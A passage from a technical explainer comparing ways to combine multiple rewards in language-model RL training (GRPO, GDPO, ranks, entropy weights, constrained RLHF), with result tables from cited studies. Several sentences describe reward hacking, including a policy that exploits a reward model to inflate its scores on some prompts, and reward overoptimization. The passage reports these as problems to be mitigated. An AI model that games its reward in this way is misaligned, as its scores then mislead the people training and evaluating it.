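GRPO treats a response that earns both rewards exactly like one that earns a single reward, as long as its rival earns neither. GDPO gives it twice the advantage. (The values are 0.71 instead of 1 because the calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.)

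Leaving out GRPO's division also separates these two cases. Liu and colleagues reply that with more responses or more rewards, this produces far fewer distinct sets of advantages than GDPO does. But more distinct sets are not necessarily better. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that under separate standardisation, responses with the same weighted total can get different advantages, and treats this as preserving information. But the difference is a distortion if a team chose its weights because it is indifferent between those responses.

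One of the examples in *GDPO* is also wrong. Three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages are all zero too, contrary to the paper's claim, because the second reward is one minus the first, so the two are exact opposites after standardisation and cancel.

A better argument for GDPO is that GRPO can turn noise into large advantages when rewards conflict. If one reward goes up as the other goes down, their sum barely varies within a group, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of that sum, which is close to zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason for using GDPO.

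### The experiments with GDPO

The tool-calling experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call outside programs in a prescribed format. One reward was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, and the other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. Training took 100 steps with four responses per question. The results, measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, are averages over five runs.

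| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Teams that drop the division to preserve the sigmoid's flattening risk a similar zero. Presumably, in many groups no response called the tools correctly and the responses differed only in format. GRPO's division gives those groups full weight. Without it, a one-point difference in format is small beside differences of up to six points in correctness. This difference in range may also explain part of GDPO's lead, but there is no control that tests this by running GRPO with the format reward multiplied by six.

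Range can't explain the mathematics results, because both rewards there were 0 or 1: one for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | Over the limit: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
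| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter and lost some accuracy, but GDPO lost less. Liu and colleagues also tested the three models on four other sets of problems. GDPO gave fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten and tied in one. The 1.5B model's accuracy under GRPO also began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, while under GDPO it kept improving.

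For programming, they trained the 7B model on 24,000 problems. With rewards for the share of tests passed and for length, GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about equally many tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and slightly fewer bugs (for example, 2.5 per cent against 3.9 on CodeContests).

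### When one reward is much easier than another

In the mathematics runs, the models reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. Liu and colleagues tried giving length a smaller weight with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. With a length weight of 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points from its value at equal weights. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

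Moderate weights may have had little effect under GDPO partly because it standardises each reward separately. If a share p of the group earns a 0-or-1 reward, standardising makes the gap between earning it and missing it 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when half the group is correct, but 4.1 when 15 of 16 responses are short enough, so halving the length weight only makes the two rewards count about equally. But GRPO, which doesn't standardise the rewards separately, hardly responded to moderate weights either, so part of the cause must be that a policy learns an easy objective first whatever its weight, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

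They address this by giving the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, so a short answer gets the length reward only if it is also correct. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent. Once the length reward was conditional, changing its weight changed answer length predictably.

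The same rule works with win probabilities. A response's clarity probability would count only if its accuracy probability were at least 0.5, which would cut P's average in the moon example from 0.646 to 0.155. The disadvantage is that the reward jumps at the threshold, so a tiny error in the accuracy score there can determine whether clarity counts. Multiplying the two probabilities serves a similar purpose without the jump.

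### Later tests and successors

The rewards in these experiments came from rules and tests, not preference data. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) is closer to the problem of combining preference reward models. It used GDPO to train an image generator on a Bradley-Terry preference reward and a checklist of whether the image matched the request. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while the combined run improved both.

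Results elsewhere are less favourable. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, compared GRPO, GDPO and a method of their own on programming, with seven rewards and Qwen2.5 coding models of four sizes. The figures are average pass rates over four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
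| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO matched GRPO except at the largest size. The comparison may be unfair to GDPO, because Hu and colleagues include the weights, which range from 0.05 to 0.60, in the rewards. If they did so before GDPO standardised the rewards, the standardisation cancelled the weights.

CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's sum of rewards but changes the divisor from the standard deviation of that sum to the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards. A group in which the rewards rise and fall together therefore gets smaller advantages. Because all the responses in a group share the divisor, a reward with a large spread still dominates the choice between them, so the scores still need to be put on a common scale.

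*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, reports four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler baseline. One crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the attempts are weak evidence about the method in general. The book's diagnosis, that correctness counted as only one of five rewards standardised alike, is still plausible. It recommends paying the other rewards only when the answer is correct, much as Liu and colleagues do.

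Standardising also makes the difference between two responses' rewards depend on the other responses in the group. In *Decomposer* (2026), by Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, a language model writes programs that reproduce a piece of music, and GDPO combines a reward for faithfulness with one for readability. A program that fails to run gets a penalty on both. Suppose three working programs have readability scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Standardising turns a difference of 0.1 into 1.22. If the group also includes a fourth program that fails and gets −1, the same difference becomes only 0.14.

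In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to care for simulated dementia patients, replacing standardised rewards with ranks spaced evenly from −1 to 1. An outlier can then be only one rank ahead of the next response. Ranks also stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, not just a shift or change of scale, but they treat narrow and wide leads alike. For the moon question, P gets 1 for clarity and −1 for accuracy, while Q gets 0 and 1, so Q has the higher total, 1 to 0.

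Ranking reduces the penalty on tied responses when one other response scores higher, but doesn't remove it, although Song and colleagues argue that ranks also avoid this penalty. In a group of eight where seven responses tie, standardising gives the tied responses −0.38 and the winner 2.65. Ranking gives them −0.14 and 1, which shrinks both values by the same factor.

### What a group cannot show

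Group standardisation discards the responses' absolute quality. It also gives every dimension the same spread on every prompt, even where the dimension hardly matters. Suppose a team adds a harmlessness model, and the three answers about the moon, all harmless, score 3.02 (P), 2.98 (Q) and 3.00 (R). The differences are noise, but standardising turns them into 1.22, −1.22 and 0. P's total becomes 1.42 and Q's −0.35, so training now favours P, the response with the mistake. With win probabilities, P gets 0.505 for harmlessness and Q gets 0.495, so Q keeps the higher average, 0.652 to 0.599.

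The constant ε doesn't prevent this, because a spread of 0.016 is usually far larger than ε. It handles the case where a reward is exactly the same for the whole group.

GRPO's division undoes the sigmoid's flattening between prompts, but not between the dimensions within a group. Applying GDPO to win probabilities undoes that too, because it stretches the remaining differences on each dimension back to full size. Here are four responses that are all much clearer than the reference, with clarity win probabilities from 0.982 to 0.999:

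| Clarity gap | Accuracy gap | GRPO on the averaged reward | GDPO on raw scores | GDPO on win probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.5 | −1.33 | 0 | −0.41 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 0 | −0.32 |

Training on the averaged reward favours accuracy, because the responses are already very likely to beat the reference on clarity. GDPO on the raw scores gives the policy no training signal, because the clarity and accuracy terms cancel. GDPO on the win probabilities makes the most accurate response less likely, even though judges would still find it clearer than the reference 98 times in 100.

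A compromise is to subtract each prompt's group mean but divide by the dimension's typical spread over the whole batch. This removes the prompt shift and the overall scale. The noise in harmlessness on the moon question stays small as long as responses to other prompts in the batch really differ in harmlessness. The method fails once responses to nearly every prompt satisfy a dimension, because then the batch's spread shrinks too.

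### One model with several outputs

Scores are easier to compare if one model produces them all from the same kind of label. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts ratings for several qualities, and a small gating network sets the weight of each rating. Ratings have a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so in principle they have no prompt shift. The scale also partly corrects itself, because a model trained on squared error predicts the expected rating, and these predictions stay close together for a quality it can't predict well.

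Such ratings cost much more to collect than choices between two responses. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tests what happens when a team has many preferences and few ratings. The researchers trained a preference model and a rating model separately, then combined their scores. In best-of-n sampling, the combination did worse than the preference model alone because the rating model was weak.

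Their solution is a single network with one output trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and others trained on ratings with squared error. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the two datasets don't have to contain the same responses. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, on prompts from a different source than the training data, this network was less prone to reward hacking than the separate models. Using the preference output alone worked about as well as averaging it with the rating outputs.

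The average has a familiar problem because it adds a Bradley-Terry score, whose zero is arbitrary, to ratings on a fixed scale. The paper proves that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating, but the guarantee includes an error term that is not necessarily small.

The averaged reward would also work with a single network that has several outputs. A clarity output and an accuracy output, each trained on its own preference pairs, would score a response in one pass instead of two. But outputs that share a network are likely to share errors, such as scoring long responses too highly, and averaging can't remove those.

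### Weights from the spread of the ratings

ENCORE, the method that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, sets the weights without any preference labels. It starts from a model that rates each response from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules. For each rule k, it computes the entropy of the ratings,

H_k = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is proportional to exp(−H_k/2), so a rule whose entropy is one unit higher counts 0.61 times as much.

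The reason is that when Li and colleagues had a Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses, rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. On the safety questions of RewardBench, ENCORE ranked 88.5 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a trained gating network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 per cent.

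Entropy measures how varied a rule's ratings are, not how reliable they are. A rule that assigned 0 or 1 by coin toss would have an entropy of 0.69, and a perfect rule that used ten levels equally often would have 2.30, so ENCORE would give the coin toss more than twice the weight of the perfect rule. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out. It shows that training gives little weight to a rule whose ratings are unrelated to people's preferences, and the paper then treats such rules as the high-entropy ones.

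Li and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a rule giving every response the same rating would get the largest weight. They think this is unlikely with a capable judge model. It would also be fairly harmless, because adding a constant doesn't change how responses are ranked. The main drawback would be that the other rules get a smaller share of the total weight, which weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty.

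When a team has labelled preference pairs, fitting a temperature to each reward model, as described earlier, is better than using entropy. The fit reduces an uninformative model's influence because that model predicts the labelled preferences poorly. Entropy is at best a substitute for this fit when there are no labels.

### Thresholds instead of weights

The remaining approach stops pursuing a reward once it is high enough. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, start from the observation that each reward model is useful only up to some score, beyond which a higher score no longer means a better response. In one version of their method, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while its average score on each dimension meets a target tᵢ:

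minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[rᵢ(x, y)] = tᵢ for every i.

The program trains on a weighted sum of the scores. Each weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises during training while the average of its score is below a target and falls once the average is above it.

Stretching the scale of the accuracy scores does no harm here, because if they all double, the target doubles too and the multiplier settles at half its former value. The prompt shift also matters little if the mix of prompts stays the same, because its average over the prompts is then part of both the score and the target.

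Finding the targets takes the most work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this for a single reward model by training several policies with no KL penalty, plotting a more reliable model's ratings against the reward, and choosing the most cautious of the turning points. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between reward models strongly affect where the turning points are, so a team with several reward models can't find each target separately. They also propose a search that adjusts the targets within one training run, but it still needs a trustworthy evaluation to optimize.

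A target for the average also doesn't constrain individual responses. An average clarity score of 7 can come from a policy that scores 10 on half the prompts, by exploiting the reward model, and 4 on the rest. The sigmoid levels off for each response separately, which limits the gain from pushing any one score very high. Targets also work well with win probabilities, since "beat the reference on accuracy 70 per cent of the time" is easier to choose and check than a target for a raw score.

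Song and colleagues use a veto for qualities that a team will not trade off at all. If a safety judge finds a violation anywhere in a conversation, the whole conversation gets a fixed negative advantage, whatever its other rewards. With their five ranked rewards, the advantages of the other conversations lie between −5 and 5, so the fixed advantage has to be below −5 to guarantee that a conversation with a violation ranks below every conversation without one.

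### The methods compared

| Method | Prompt shift | Scale | Bounded | Reference response | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running z-scores | Remains | Equal overall, unequal within prompts | No | No | Recent scores |
| Min-max scaling | Remains | Equal ranges, sensitive to outliers | Yes | No | Recent scores |
| GDPO | Removed | Removed | Yes, depending on group and batch | No | Several responses per prompt |
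| Ranks within the group | Removed | Removed | Yes | No | Several responses per prompt |
| Several rating outputs | Absent in principle | Set by the rating scale | Roughly | No | Ratings for every quality |
| Entropy weights | Remains if present | Remains | Only if the ratings are | No | Many ratings, no preference labels |
| Thresholds with multipliers | Absorbed by the targets | Absorbed by the multipliers | Only on average | No | A trusted evaluation to set the targets |
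| Averaged win probabilities | Removed | Remains, unless a team fits temperatures | Yes | Yes | Scored references, and labelled pairs for the temperatures |
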